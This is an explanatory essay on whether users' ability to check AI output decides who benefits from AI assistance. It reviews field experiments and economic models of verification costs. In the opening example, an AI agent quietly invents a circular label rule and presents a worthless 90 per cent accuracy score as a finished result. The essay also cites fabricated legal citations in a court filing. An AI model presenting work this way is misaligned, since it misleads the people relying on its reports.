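# Does the ability to check AI output decide who benefits from AI assistance?

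## What does it mean to check an AI's work, and why might it decide who gains?

Generative AI systems now produce text, code and analysis faster than people can judge the output. Economists who study these systems want to know who gains from them, and in particular whether the same tool helps beginners or experts more. One hypothesis is that the answer depends on verification capacity, which is a user's ability to tell correct from incorrect AI output, given their knowledge, tools and time.

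Two analysts at a large company might each ask an AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company's data don't show who has left, so the agent makes up a rule, for instance that people with long hours and few meetings count as leavers. It then trains a model to predict leavers from hours and meetings. The model's measured accuracy is about 90 per cent, but the figure is worthless because the model has only recovered the agent's rule. One analyst notices this and starts again with a better plan. The other sees a finished document with a high score and sends it to his manager. The same draft saves the first analyst some work but may lead the second analyst's company to make a bad decision.

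Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave this task to 20 professionals at a large technology company, who each had 30 minutes with the same agent. The written brief warned them that the data lacked a record of departures. Fifteen of them trained a model, and 11 of those models had the circular flaw. Two experts noticed the flaw in their own model, but no novice did. The sample is too small to settle the question, and Ma and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about what they had built, and the experts with low scores had left most of the job to the agent. A user's catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the user notices and does not use, therefore depends on whether they check the output as well as on whether they are able to recognize errors in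 it.

The hypothesis predicts that when AI output contains errors that matter and users have to find them, people who are better able to check the output should gain more from AI. When the output is seldom wrong, or somebody has checked it before it reaches the user, that advantage should shrink, and weaker users may gain the most. Dang and Nguyen (2026) come closest to stating the hypothesis in this form in *Verified, not generated*, which is about students. They use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner must supply to separate usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. Weaker students have the least to supply. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about whole economies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*: once machines do work cheaply, the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify it. It would count against the hypothesis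 if equally skilled users gained equally regardless of what share of the errors they caught, or if beginners gained most from error-prone output that nobody had checked.

### Four ways of checking

People check AI output to decide whether to rely on it. They can recognise a good answer on sight, run a test, compare the output with a source, or wait to see what happens. These methods take different amounts of time and effort.

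Recognition is the quickest way to check. A data scientist with years of experience who reads that a model predicts resignations with 90 per cent accuracy from calendar data will probably be suspicious within seconds. A reader without that experience also forms an impression of quality, but from layout and fluency, which AI systems produce whether or not the content is right. Ma and colleagues found that participants who trusted the agent more at the outset were more confident in their results at the end, but graders rated those results no higher.

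Running a test takes less expertise than judging the work by reading it. Anyone can start a program and see whether it crashes, and a programmer with a thorough set of test cases can judge a piece of code without reading much of it. But someone still has to decide what to test for. The attrition model passed a test of accuracy, but its score could hardly have come out low, so the second analyst was wrong to accept it.

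To compare an output with a source, the user needs access to the source and enough understanding to see whether it supports the claim. This is often easy. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of clicking on a web address produced by an AI to check it. It also imagines a user who wants one number from a table in each of a million PDF files. Nobody could check all of the numbers, even though each one is easy to check. Even experts with the sources at hand skip the checking. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion full of fabricated citations. The opposing lawyers found them, although the firm surely had people who could have looked up the cases.

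Waiting for the outcome takes the least expertise but the most time. The company in the example could save the predictions and count the departures a year later. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their cost of checking. A compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, rejects a faulty line in milliseconds, but an investment in a young company may take years to prove good or bad. They say experience shortens the wait because an expert can foresee part of the outcome. By the time the outcome is known, the user has usually acted on the output. Outcomes are also noisy. A shopkeeper whose sales fall after she follows an AI's advice on prices cannot easily tell whether the cause was the advice or a rainy month.

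### When checking is easier than doing

An unskilled user can benefit safely from AI if checking the work takes less knowledge than doing it. The clearest examples are in mathematics. Solving a differential equation can take a trick that a student would never think of, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that a solution can be justified by substituting it into the equation, however it was found. Suppose an AI proposes y = sin x as a solution of y″ + y = 0. Differentiating sin x twice gives −sin x, and −sin x + sin x = 0, so the proposal is right. To check this, the user needs to know how to differentiate but not how to solve differential equations.

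*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI training, adds two examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A sudoku is slow to fill in but quick to check, and a large website takes engineers years to build, but a layperson can see whether it is working. The website example holds only for what a visitor can see, such as whether photographs load, and not for whether the site leaks passwords. Unlike a sudoku's rules, which cover everything that makes a solution right, the visitor's check covers only part of what the site's owner needs.

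Checking some kinds of work means redoing much of it. A reviewer judging a business strategy has to think about the customers, the competitors and the plans that weren't chosen, and a doctor confirming a diagnosis has to consider the other diseases that could produce the same symptoms. According to *LLM's Verification Problem*, fully checking a translated paragraph amounts to translating it again. Checking can even take longer than doing the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of an essay whose facts take longer to check than the essay took to write, and a new diet that takes one sentence to propose and years to evaluate.

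Frey draws a pessimistic conclusion from such cases. He argues that if people must verify AI output, they still need the knowledge the AI was supposed to replace, a burden he calls a "verification tax". His argument is strong for the strategy and the diagnosis but much weaker for the differential equation, because checking a solution takes far less knowledge than finding one. The right aids can also make work easier to check. An answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does something similar for code. Someone has to prepare these aids, but many users can then check work with little effort.

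### Measuring who gains

Baseline skill is how well a person does the task without AI. Headroom is how much they could still improve. Someone who scores 40 out of 100 has 60 points to gain, and someone who scores 90 has ten. Headroom alone can make beginners gain most, even if the ability to check AI output makes no difference. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* reports a randomised experiment from 2026 with a general task that required no specialist knowledge. Without AI, participants with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations (a unit based on the typical spread of scores). With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large.

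*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on founders, concludes that expertise may affect both how much users stand to gain from AI and how well they can evaluate its output. Beginners have more room to improve but are usually less able to catch errors. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a study that groups people by experience or schooling also groups them by both room to improve and ability to check AI output.

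Economists say AI access has a heterogeneous effect when it affects groups differently. AI levels when it narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers, and widens when it enlarges that gap. If novices rise from 40 points to 70 and experts from 80 to 85, the gap falls from 40 points to 15, so AI has levelled. Both terms refer only to performance on a task, and the effects on wages and jobs can differ. Lichtinger reports in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed.

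Two research designs supply most of the evidence in this field. One is the randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the AI. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a later difference in their work reflects the AI's effect. Researchers can estimate that effect separately for novices and experts. But because they don't assign expertise by chance, experts may also differ from novices in confidence or in the problems they bring to the AI, and any of these differences could explain why the AI affects the two groups differently.

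When researchers cannot assign AI at random, they can compare the change over time in a group that received it with the change in a group that did not. Dang and Nguyen did this with a first-year economics course. In 2024/25, the second half of the course gained AI-generated study materials, checked by a tutor, while the first half gained nothing comparable. They compared the gap in marks between the two halves with the previous year's gap and estimated an advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50 for the second half. The method assumes that the gap would otherwise have been the same in both years. Dang and Nguyen worry that students may have shifted revision time towards the half with the new materials.

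### The conflicting results

The first studies mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers. Rinehart (2026) summarises them in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee. Novice customer support agents gained far more than experienced ones. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang with 453 college-educated workers, access to ChatGPT cut writing time by about 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, and the weaker writers benefited more. Law students all worked faster with AI help, and the least skilled sped up the most.

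Some later results did not fit the pattern. Among Kenyan small-business owners with an AI adviser, strong performers did better and weak performers did worse. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomised experiment with 318 university students, found that those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge tended to use AI more critically and to benefit more. The findings do not divide neatly by date, since the education experiment in which three-quarters of the gap closed also appeared in 2026.

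Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence much as the hypothesis does in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization. They find that AI tends to narrow gaps between workers in simple tasks and can widen them in work that calls for judgement, especially when users lack the expertise to validate the output. But the evidence also fits other explanations. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review by economists, notes that the experiments in which AI narrowed gaps typically gave everyone a defined task and often some training, and that people who are already skilled gain the advantage once everyone chooses what to use AI for. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) present a formal model in which inequality can first fall and then rise as the technology improves, depending on how workers'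 skills compare with the machine's.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) test the idea more directly by measuring how well people elicit, filter and verify AI output, rather than relying on expertise. Their participants studied a technical subject on their own, some with AI and some with traditional materials. This ability predicted who gained from the AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who scored low on it benefited little from the AI or even did worse with it. This seems to support the hypothesis, although the measure combines the ability to spot bad answers with the ability to get good ones in the first place.

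The work that users have to check grew while researchers were collecting these results. In 2023 a customer support agent might read a suggested reply and judge it in seconds, and Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular uses of AI clustered where people could check that fast. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that by 2026 the tools could write thousands of lines of code in minutes, and systems were producing more than any one person could realistically audit. Murray adds that the length of tasks these systems can complete is doubling over short periods, and longer tasks are harder and often slower to check. One expert whom Ma and colleagues watched gave the whole attrition task to three AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing their work.

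## When would the ability to check change who gains, and by how much?

How much a person gains from AI depends on how well they do the task alone, how often the AI is right and how many of its errors they catch. A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how these factors combine under the hypothesis, but it cannot estimate anyone's real gains.

### A model of one task

A user working alone succeeds with probability s. An AI's draft is right with probability p. The user keeps every right draft, catches a share d of the wrong ones and redoes those tasks alone, again succeeding with probability s. The other wrong drafts slip through. A task can therefore end well in two ways: the draft was right, or it was wrong but the user caught it and then did the work correctly. Adding the two probabilities gives:

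success with AI = p + (1 − p) × d × s

Subtracting s from this figure gives the user's gain. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same formula in a larger model of how workers decide what to hand to an AI.

Suppose a novice working alone succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks and catches none of the AI's errors, while an expert working alone succeeds on 90 per cent and catches 95 per cent of the AI's errors. The table shows success rates for these two, a novice who checks as well as the expert, and an expert who does not check.

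| User | Working alone | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who catches no errors | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Novice who catches 95% of errors | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Expert who catches no errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Expert who catches 95% of errors | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With the better AI, the novice who never checks gains 0.50, almost six times the expert's gain of about 0.09 from checking, because the expert could gain at most 0.10. With the worse AI, the same novice loses 0.10 by accepting drafts that are less reliable than their own work. The expert's performance stays about the same because they reject most of the drafts and do the work themselves.

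The two novices have the same headroom, so any difference in their gains comes from checking. Checking helps much more with the worse AI, where it turns a loss of 0.10 into a gain of about 0.17, than with the better AI, where it adds only 0.04.

Headroom can matter more than checking even when the AI is often wrong. Without AI, the expert leads the novice by 0.50. With AI, the expert's lead over a novice who never checks is (1 − p) × 0.95 × 0.9, which is smaller than 0.50 when p is above about 0.42. So an AI that is wrong half the time would still narrow the gap, because the novice would gain 0.10 and the expert about 0.03. This qualifies the hypothesis, since frequent errors make checking more valuable to any given user but don't guarantee that experts gain more than novices. A study in which novices gain most also doesn't show that checking is unimportant, because those novices might have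 gained even more if they had been able to check.

Catching an error also helps more when the person can fix it. With the worse AI, going from catching no errors to catching 95 per cent of them raises the novice's success rate by 27 percentage points and the expert's by 60. The novice gains less because their replacement work fails six times in ten. A novice who could pass the rejected drafts to the expert would succeed 90 per cent of the time, as often as the expert does.

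In the model, checkers never reject a correct draft, which makes checking look more useful than it may be. Suppose the novice who catches 95 per cent of errors also rejects a tenth of the correct drafts and redoes them. With the better AI, this novice's success rate drops from 0.94 to 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 from accepting every draft. When the AI is much better than the user, rejecting a few correct drafts can cancel the whole benefit of checking.

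Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients to show how real data could be put into the formula. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched an expert panel's on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician was correct in 44.7 per cent of cases alone, the AI in 36.8 per cent, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5 per cent. The formula gives that last figure if the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 95 per cent for the imaginary expert. But the AI was right about 14 patients and the clinician using it about 15, so the estimate rests on a difference of one patient. Huang and colleagues offer it as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence for their model.

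### What checking costs in time

Suppose that doing the task alone takes 60 minutes, checking a draft takes c minutes and producing the draft takes no time. The expert checks every draft and redoes the ones they reject, so a task takes c + (1 − p) × d × 60 minutes on average. With the worse AI, redoing rejected drafts takes an average of 40 minutes per task, so the expert breaks even if a check takes 20 minutes and loses about 10 minutes per task if it takes 30. With the better AI, redoing takes only about 6 minutes on average, so the expert saves time as long as a check takes less than about 54 minutes.

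The novice who never checks saves the full hour with either AI, and is the most productive user in the model if only time is counted. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a figure for time saved means little without a count of the errors that got through, and proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. With the worse AI, the novice saves 60 minutes and the chance of failure rises by 0.10, which gives 600 minutes saved per extra failure. Even this novice therefore saves time overall if fixing a failed task takes less than ten hours.

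One estimate of how long real checks take comes from GDPval, a set of tests OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of working in which an expert reviews the AI's draft, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and finally does the task by hand if that fails. By Lijo's reading of the data, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. Scaled to the model's 60-minute task, a check would take about 16 minutes. An expert who reviews everything can therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast as before, however quick and accurate the AI becomes, unless reviewing gets faster.

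Graders spent the 109 minutes comparing pieces of work, so an ordinary review might take more or less time. Patwardhan and colleagues also report that two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71 per cent of the time, which suggests that many professional tasks have no agreed line between a right draft and a wrong one. The clinician's checks took longer relative to the task, at an estimated 107 seconds against 172.5 seconds for an unaided diagnosis. That is equivalent to 37 minutes in the model, and the expert would then save time only if the AI were right at least about 60 per cent of the time.

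*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, distinguishes copying named entries out of documents from work that consists mostly of judgement. Checking copied entries takes far less effort than copying them, so a tool is worth using even if someone reviews every output. Checking a judgement takes nearly as much effort as making it, so the tool is not worth using. If the model is right, how quick a check must be depends on how good the AI is. With a good AI, even a slow check can still save some time, but with a bad one the check must take less than a third as long as the job.

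### What an error costs

Now suppose the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the novice passes on ten of its errors. The expert passes on 0.5 on average, and gets about one more task wrong when redoing it. Their success rates differ by less than one percentage point. That gap is harmless if the errors are awkward sentences in emails, but it could be fatal if they are wrong doses in prescriptions.

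Checking also takes more time per error caught as errors become rarer. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 drafts takes 333 hours. With the AI that is right 30 per cent of the time, an expert would catch 665 of the 700 errors in that time, or one every half hour. With the AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the expert would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 errors, or one about every 35 hours. A sensible expert would stop checking unless catching an error was worth more than 35 hours of work.

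Lijo calculates when checking is worthwhile for someone who can decide how long to look. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find if there is one, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI errs keeps looking until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85 per cent. The share of errors in the finished work is therefore the same whether the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time or 30. A better AI makes this worker faster but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result assumes that each further minute of looking is equally likely to find an error that is still there. Under other assumptions, the share of errors left in the finished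 work varies somewhat.

Few users know the AI's error rate, and misjudging it wastes time. If the AI in Lijo's example is wrong in 20 per cent of drafts and the worker thinks it is wrong in 2 per cent, the worker saves about 12 minutes per task by the clock but loses about 33 once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes. So a user's gain depends on how accurately they estimate the AI's error rate as well as on their skill at finding errors.

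Workers also choose whether to use the AI at all, and Huang and colleagues show that this can make a better AI lead to worse work. In an example based on their illustrative settings, a worker who cannot check the AI's output succeeds 75 per cent of the time alone. Success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2 points. If the AI is right half the time, handing over the task saves that effort but lowers the expected payoff from the result by 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 points, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 65 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1.4 points, so the worker hands the task over and the success rate drops from 75 to 65 per cent.

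The worker's choice is rational, but it leaves the employer, who values success 26 points more than failure, worse off. A worker who was good at checking could have delegated the same task and caught many of the errors. In this model, a small difference in the ability to check can lead one worker to delegate and check the output while another works by hand, so two similar workers may get quite different results.

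### The same trade-off across a whole economy

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to every task in an economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as computers and data improve. The cost to verify the result is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is the wage of the person checking, t is the wait for the outcome, and S is the checker's experience. Experience shortens the wait but also raises the checker's wage. An expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much makes verification 50 per cent more expensive.

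These costs determine two shares. The first, which Catalini and colleagues call agent measurability, is the share of tasks that a machine can do for less than a human's wage. The second, human measurability, is the share whose results people can afford to verify, given the most that anyone would pay for the check, B. If the tasks i lie along a line from 0 to 1, the shares are:

mₐ = ∫₀¹ 1[cost to automate i < w] di

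mₕ = ∫₀¹ 1[cost to verify i < B] di

The expression 1[…] equals 1 for a task that meets the condition and 0 otherwise, so each integral adds up the tasks that qualify. The difference between the shares, mₐ − mₕ, is the "measurability gap". Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen because computing power grows much faster than human experience. Experience may even shrink if AI takes over the junior work that gives people experience.

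The two conditions also sort tasks into four zones. The numbers in the table are an invented example with 100 tasks.

| | People can afford to verify it | Verifying it costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: 25 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 15 tasks |

A short program with good tests would fall in the safe industrial zone, and a ten-year business plan that an AI writes in a minute would fall in the runaway risk zone. Repairing a leaking pipe is artisan work, since it is hard to automate but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped. Mentoring a colleague over many years is hard to automate and to verify.

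In this example, machines can cheaply do 60 tasks and people can afford to verify 60, so the measurability gap is zero. Yet 25 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to use AI and nobody can afford to check it. The gap equals the runaway risk zone minus the artisan zone, which here also contains 25 tasks. If the artisan zone is larger, the gap is negative. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone, so its size is more useful to watch than the gap.

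If computing became cheap enough for machines to do all 100 tasks, the 25 artisan tasks would move into the safe zone and the 15 tacit tasks into the risk zone. People could still verify only 60 of the tasks, so Catalini and colleagues expect verification to be the scarce resource.

### Judgement as the scarce skill

Older work in economics treats judgement as the scarce human contribution. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as a prediction technology and define judgement as the effort of working out how good or bad each outcome would be (its payoff). An AI may predict that a loan applicant has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, but someone has to decide how much worse a default is than turning away a good customer.

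In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), the same economists use this distinction to predict who gains. If skilled workers do better mainly because they are better at predicting, for instance, which reply will solve a customer's problem, AI narrows the gap between them and less skilled workers by giving everyone that prediction. If their advantage comes from judgement, AI makes that judgement more valuable and the gap widens.

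*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this idea formally. A worker improves a piece of work in rounds and stops when they can't see anything more to improve. "Opportunity judgement" is the skill of seeing the next improvement. "Payoff judgement" is knowing what to do with a result, which includes being able to tell whether a draft does the job. The tool replaces a third skill, implementation, which means carrying out the improvement.

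In the version they solve, the value a better tool adds in each round is inversely proportional to a worker's implementation skill, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost. The boost applies in every round, so the total gain also depends on the number of rounds. Ignoring any discount for delay, a worker who spots the next improvement half the time can expect one round of improvement, and one who spots it 80 per cent of the time can expect four. If the first worker also has half the second's implementation skill, the second still gains twice as much from the tool overall.

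Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality can fall at first, as the tool makes up for poor implementation, and rise later, as differences in judgement come to dominate. They suggest that the early studies in which AI reduced inequality may come from the first phase. Their mathematics only partly supports this account. Inequality still falls and then rises in a special case of their model where everyone has the same judgement, so the later rise doesn't have to come from differences in judgement.

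Judgement overlaps with the ability to check AI output but is broader. It includes telling whether a draft does the job, which is a kind of checking, and also seeing what to improve next. A user could catch every error in a report and not notice that it answers the wrong question.

Catalini and colleagues differ from this work in two ways. Agrawal and colleagues assume a lasting "flexibility gap" between people, who can adapt, and fully automated systems, which have to follow judgements that someone specified in advance. Catalini and colleagues expect that gap to close as AI systems learn to simulate the results of their actions. They also argue that being able to judge work well is different from being able to judge enough of it. A manager who can recognise good work from one agent may not have time to look at the work of a hundred. At 109 minutes per review, checking one GDPval task from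 each of a hundred agents would take a reviewer about 180 hours.

### Does checking stay tied to human time?

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's work, states the assumption that the time a human needs to check AI output is "fixed by biology". The formula for the cost to verify is less rigid, because tools that reveal faults sooner reduce t, and practice on simulated cases can raise S. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both. They are much more sceptical about having AI do the checking, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

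Part of the assumption is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test for a piece of code. Under that definition, verification remains human work no matter how much checking machines take over. People still have to choose the tests, but the definition doesn't determine how much work that leaves them. In the worked model, tests that cut the expert's check from 30 minutes to 10 would turn a loss of ten minutes per task into a gain of ten, whether the tests counted as verification or execution.

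People can also check a sample instead of every output. In Lijo's example, someone who wants 95 per cent confidence that the AI errs in no more than 0.85 per cent of drafts needs to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The same evidence can then cover a million more drafts, but only while the AI and the type of task stay the same. A high-stakes task would need a far larger sample. Still, sampling can make the human time needed per draft very small, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how much AI work people can safely use.

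The framework also undervalues unverified work. In its equation for production, AI labour adds to useful output only if people can feasibly verify it, and the rest drains resources. But in the worked model, the novice who never checks gains 0.50 from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, because most of the unverified drafts are right. Catalini and colleagues reduce the harm they assign to unverified work when AI systems follow human intentions closely, but they still give it no credit for being useful. Their account fits work in which one undetected error can undo the value of many good outputs, but it fits everyday low-stakes work much less well.

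The assumption seems most likely to hold for tasks whose results take years to appear. These tasks have no quick test and no sample of finished cases, so the checker has to rely on experience, which takes a long time to build.

Even where it holds, the framework describes which tasks an economy can safely hand to machines, and it offers little insight into which of two users gains more from the same tool. One could extend it by giving each user their own level of experience. At the same wage, a user with twice the experience could then afford to verify tasks whose results take twice as long to appear, so experts could safely use AI for more kinds of work. But the framework doesn't include how well each person does the task without AI, so it can't account for headroom, which is why the novice gains most from a good AI in the worked model.

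## Why did the least skilled customer support workers gain the most?

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers the most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers owned small businesses in the United States. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

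The company gave some of these agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant followed the chat and suggested replies, sometimes with a link to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

### The rollout and the results

Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because each first had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people taught the sessions, and the budget was limited. The share of agents in an average team who had the assistant rose from about 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the different start times to compare the change in each agent's performance after getting the assistant with the change among agents who did not have it yet.

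Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favoured stronger agents. Agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing changes in each agent's performance accounts for this difference in starting level, but the comparison would still be biased if managers had picked agents who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect from the date when the first member of an agent's team got access, and found similar gains in speed. A pilot that assigned the assistant at random among about 50 agents also gave similar results, although the records did not show who was in the control group.

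Before they had the assistant, agents resolved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. Access to it raised that by 0.30, or 15 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as agents handled about 15 per cent more chats an hour. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Customer satisfaction stayed the same.

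The gain varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked them by an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The weakest fifth resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour with the assistant, and the strongest fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent overall. (Many accounts still quote the 2023 draft, which gave 34 per cent for this group and 14 per cent for the average agent.) With the assistant, the best agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

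The assistant also helped new agents improve faster. They started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. On several measures, agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Studies that sort workers by past performance can exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap between them. Someone who had a bad month just before the assistant arrived would probably have improved without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that productivity rose at every skill level, with no strong sign that the groups were moving back towards the average. The result for new agents avoids the problem because luck does not affect how long someone has worked at a company.

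### How the weaker agents improved

The assistant's developers trained it on past conversations labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to the conversations of top performers. These agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. They also handle angry customers well, which Li told MIT Sloan can take six months of getting yelled at to learn. A novice with the assistant could use some of these habits in the first week.

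Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of this in the text of the chats. They scored the similarity of agents' messages from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning. The similarity between weak and strong agents was steady at 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. That is a fairly large change, because a single agent's messages from different months scored only about 0.67. Weaker agents also changed their writing more than strong ones did. They call this evidence suggestive, because a chat's text also depends on what the customer asks about.

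Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. On average, agents adopted 38 per cent of the suggestions they received. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10 per cent more productive, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25 per cent. This does not prove that following suggestions caused the larger gains, because agents chose how many to follow, and those with the most to gain may have chosen to follow more. Agents who at first adopted fewer than 20 per cent of suggestions had raised that rate by more than half by their fifth month.

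The time saved also depended on the type of problem. The assistant shortened chats by about 10 per cent on the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, by 14 per cent on moderately rare topics, and by 11 per cent on the rarest. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, and the assistant had few past conversations to draw on for the rarest problems. Moderately rare problems had come up often enough at the company to train the assistant, but any one agent had seldom handled them. Among topics that were equally common overall, agents saved the most time on the problems they knew least well.

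Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages to test whether agents had learned anything lasting from the assistant. In one outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing it, and almost all chats went without suggestions. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first got it, compared with 10 to 15 per cent faster when it was working. Agents are unlikely to have worked better without help than with it, so the larger figure probably reflects the small number of outages or an unusual mix of customers.

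Agents who lost the assistant in an outage one month after getting it were not much faster than before they had it, but agents who lost it after three months were. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. This is what we would expect if agents learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted. However, the outage results and the results by topic measure only how long chats lasted, because the company did not record solutions chat by chat. They show that agents stayed fast, but not whether they solved as many problems.

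### Did the novices need to judge the advice?

These findings seem to count against the hypothesis that gains go to people who can check AI output. The agents with the least expertise gained the most, and they did so by taking the AI's advice. They saved the most time on unfamiliar problems, where bad suggestions would have been hardest for them to spot.

The hypothesis, though, is about output with errors that matter and that the user has to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how often the suggestions were wrong or how many of the wrong ones agents caught. They do describe features of the system that probably kept harmful errors rare. The developers had trained it on conversations with known results, so much of the work of separating good replies from bad was done before a novice saw any suggestions. It made no suggestion on topics where it had too little data. Agents also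 received advice one message at a time, during a live conversation. If a suggested fix did not work, the customer would usually say so within minutes, and the agent could try something else after losing only a little time.

This explanation is inferred from the assistant's design, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not test it. They attribute the gains to good practice spreading from strong agents to weak ones. Some of their results are consistent with the advice being mostly sound. The share of problems solved did not fall as agents sped up, and customers asked to speak to a manager about 25 per cent less often. If the advice was sound, headroom is enough to explain who gained, as it was for the better AI in the worked model.

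Agents in the study rejected more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, and weak and strong agents rejected similar shares, so the study also does not show that novices followed advice blindly. The published figures do not show whether novices rejected mostly poor suggestions or rejected suggestions more or less at random.

### A test of whether strong agents screen better

A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba comes closer to measuring this. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and similar requests by chat. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click.

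At the end of every chat, the agent records the type of problem. Ni and colleagues compared this record with the type of problem the assistant's suggestion implied, and treated a mismatch as a sign of a poor suggestion. The fifth of agents with the highest earlier customer ratings used suggestions in 19.7 per cent of chats where the two matched and 15.5 per cent where they did not, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. For the fifth with the lowest ratings, the rates were 40.4 and 37.0 per cent, a gap of 3.4 points. Ni and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that the strongest agents detected errors better.

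The strongest agents were somewhat more selective relative to how much they used the assistant. They cut their use by about a fifth when the suggestion did not match, while the weakest agents cut theirs by about a twelfth. But most of the difference between the groups comes from the strongest agents' general reluctance to use the tool, not from skill at catching mismatches. They ignored 84 per cent of the mismatched suggestions, but also 80 per cent of the matching ones.

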